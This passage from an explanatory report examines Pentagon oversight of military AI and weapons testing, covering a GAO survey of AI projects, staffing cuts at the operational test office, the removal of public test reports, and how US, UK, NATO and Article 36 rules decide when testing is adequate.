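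GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, and it cautioned that its results can't show how common the problems are. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. Even if the ten had been a random sample, three "don't know" answers would suggest only that the true share was somewhere between 7 and 65 per cent. The survey does show that such gaps exist, in projects that officials knew auditors were examining. GAO collected officials' answers and did not test the systems, so the survey can't show whether any of the ten works well.

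Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) describes obstacles to testing identified in some responses. According to an Air Force response, companies were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. According to a Marine Corps response, responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified systems.

### Who is supposed to close the gaps?

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) has overall responsibility for these principles, while the services and agencies carry them out. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, the department had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan.

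The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. During that time, four parts of the department had problems that they thought collaboration could have eased. The council has no charter that defines its duties or how often it must meet.

The CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary. Since August 2025, it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also has to approve autonomous weapons before development. The Responsible AI Division's task is to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. Good testing can do this, because a unit is more likely to use a tool whose limits it knows. But when a test reveals a serious fault, the division's aim of speeding up adoption can conflict with the need to hold the system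 back.

The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that it had done neither by 22 October. CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The operational test office is more independent of developers than the CDAO, but it has become much smaller. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to GAO figures in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He also removed all but one of its senior executives and ended its contractor support within seven days.

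News reports at the time described a smaller cut. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff before the order, including 82 civilians, and 46 after it. The counts probably differ because GAO counted authorised posts, about a third of which were vacant, while the journalists counted people. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

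The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some of this drop was harmless. GAO found that the office removed some programmes because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because it judged that they no longer needed oversight.

The shorter list did not fully offset the loss of staff. The office went from about 2.8 programmes per person (265 programmes and 94 people) to about 3.8 per position (173 programmes and 45 positions). The remaining staff also had fewer contractors to help them, and some had to cover subjects outside their background. GAO found that losing one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

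Some of the largest gaps are in programmes that the Pentagon wants to field quickly. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that lets the services skip many of the usual steps. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of this route. Staff told GAO that the services might use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require.

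Hegseth argued that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and the department expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. The services have their own test agencies, so some duplication is likely. Hegseth was also willing to accept less certainty in exchange for faster fielding. In November 2025, he announced that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

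Critics doubted that duplication was the real reason. Several anonymous sources told Defense News that the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defence project, had angered senior leaders, Military Times reported in 2025. Outsiders can't verify that account. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that a "skeleton crew" might be unable to oversee critical programmes.

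GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", though it didn't assess the motive for them. It warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but it didn't report a confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the cuts have been harmless, because a smaller test office is less likely to find one.

Hegseth has also reorganised the officials who buy weapons. He replaced programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", and in mid-2026 ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. A single manager may notice that several drones share one faulty model, which separate programme offices could miss. But because that manager is responsible for delivering the drones, someone independent still needs to judge their tests.

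### Test reports removed from public view

In the summer of 2026, the operational test office took its annual reports off its public website. Readers now need a Defense Department access card, even to read reports that had been public for years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A department official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

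The concern is plausible. A reader could learn from one report that a radar struggles in heavy rain, and from another that a missile depends on that radar. AI makes it easy to find thousands of such connections. But removing old reports does little to prevent this, since other governments have had years to copy them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group, has also put the removed reports in its own archive. The argument is stronger for future reports, although the office could have withheld sensitive details and still published whether each test was adequate.

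Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation from Hegseth. They argued that public reports help ensure the department fixes serious faults before they injure or kill its troops. The law also requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress, according to Military Times.

Publicity matters more for this office than for one with a veto, because its director can only report that a weapon is bad and leave others to act. Congress should still receive the reports, but journalists, independent researchers and most voters can no longer read them. Outsiders learned from earlier reports, for example, that Patriot crews still lacked adequate training ten years after the attacks on friendly aircraft.

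### British, NATO and international rules

Other rules divide the decision differently, but none of the main ones sets a minimum reliability or number of trials:

| Rules | Who decides | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Senior defence officials | The weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy |
| UK JSP 936 | Officials responsible for the project, with riskier cases going to more senior people | The system performs within acceptable limits set for its use |
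| NATO's principles for AI | Member states, and NATO for its own systems | Testing covers the defined uses throughout the system's life |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | The state that develops or acquires the weapon | The state can determine whether using the weapon would be lawful |

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The reliability principle requires systems to perform "within acceptable performance parameters" and requires regular review of those parameters, especially when a system learns or moves to a new context. Each project therefore has to choose its own figures for acceptable performance. Senior officers for responsible AI oversee this work in the different parts of the ministry.

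British safety practice also requires the people responsible for a hazard to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If £50,000 of extra trials could prevent several deaths, a programme can't stop testing merely because it has met a minimum standard. To apply this rule, officials need to estimate what the extra trials would achieve, and such estimates are uncertain for new AI.

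NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, require "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within those uses throughout a system's life. A vehicle recogniser can meet this requirement more easily than a general-purpose language model. The alliance leaves decisions about national weapons to its members, so two allies could examine the same evidence and reach different decisions.

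Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires each state that has joined the treaty to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The UK has joined, and military lawyers carry out its reviews. The United States has not joined, but its own rules require similar reviews. A weapon can fail a legal review even if it performs well in trials.

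Lawyers need test evidence because the law forbids, among other things, weapons that an armed force can't direct at a specific military target. The same test result may lead to different conclusions in different places. Suppose a munition recognises 95 per cent of missile launchers, mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for launchers, and attacks everything it identifies as one:

| Where it searches | Launchers among 100,000 vehicles | Launchers attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share of attacks |
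|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military area | 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 1% |
| City | 100 | 95 | 999 | 91% |

The munition is equally accurate in both places, but no lawyer could reasonably approve its use in the city. Reviewers therefore have to consider both the weapon's error rates and where a force will use it, and they may set limits on its use as a condition of approval.

A state also has to decide whether an update creates a new weapon that needs another review. Changing the colour of the operator's display clearly doesn't. Retraining the munition to attack a new type of vehicle could change whom it kills, so lawyers should review it again. In cases between these, lawyers depend on testers to tell them how the update has changed the system's behaviour.

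Article 36 doesn't require states to disclose their reviews. Only a minority of states are known to have a formal process, and most keep the results secret, so outsiders usually can't tell how much test evidence the lawyers saw.
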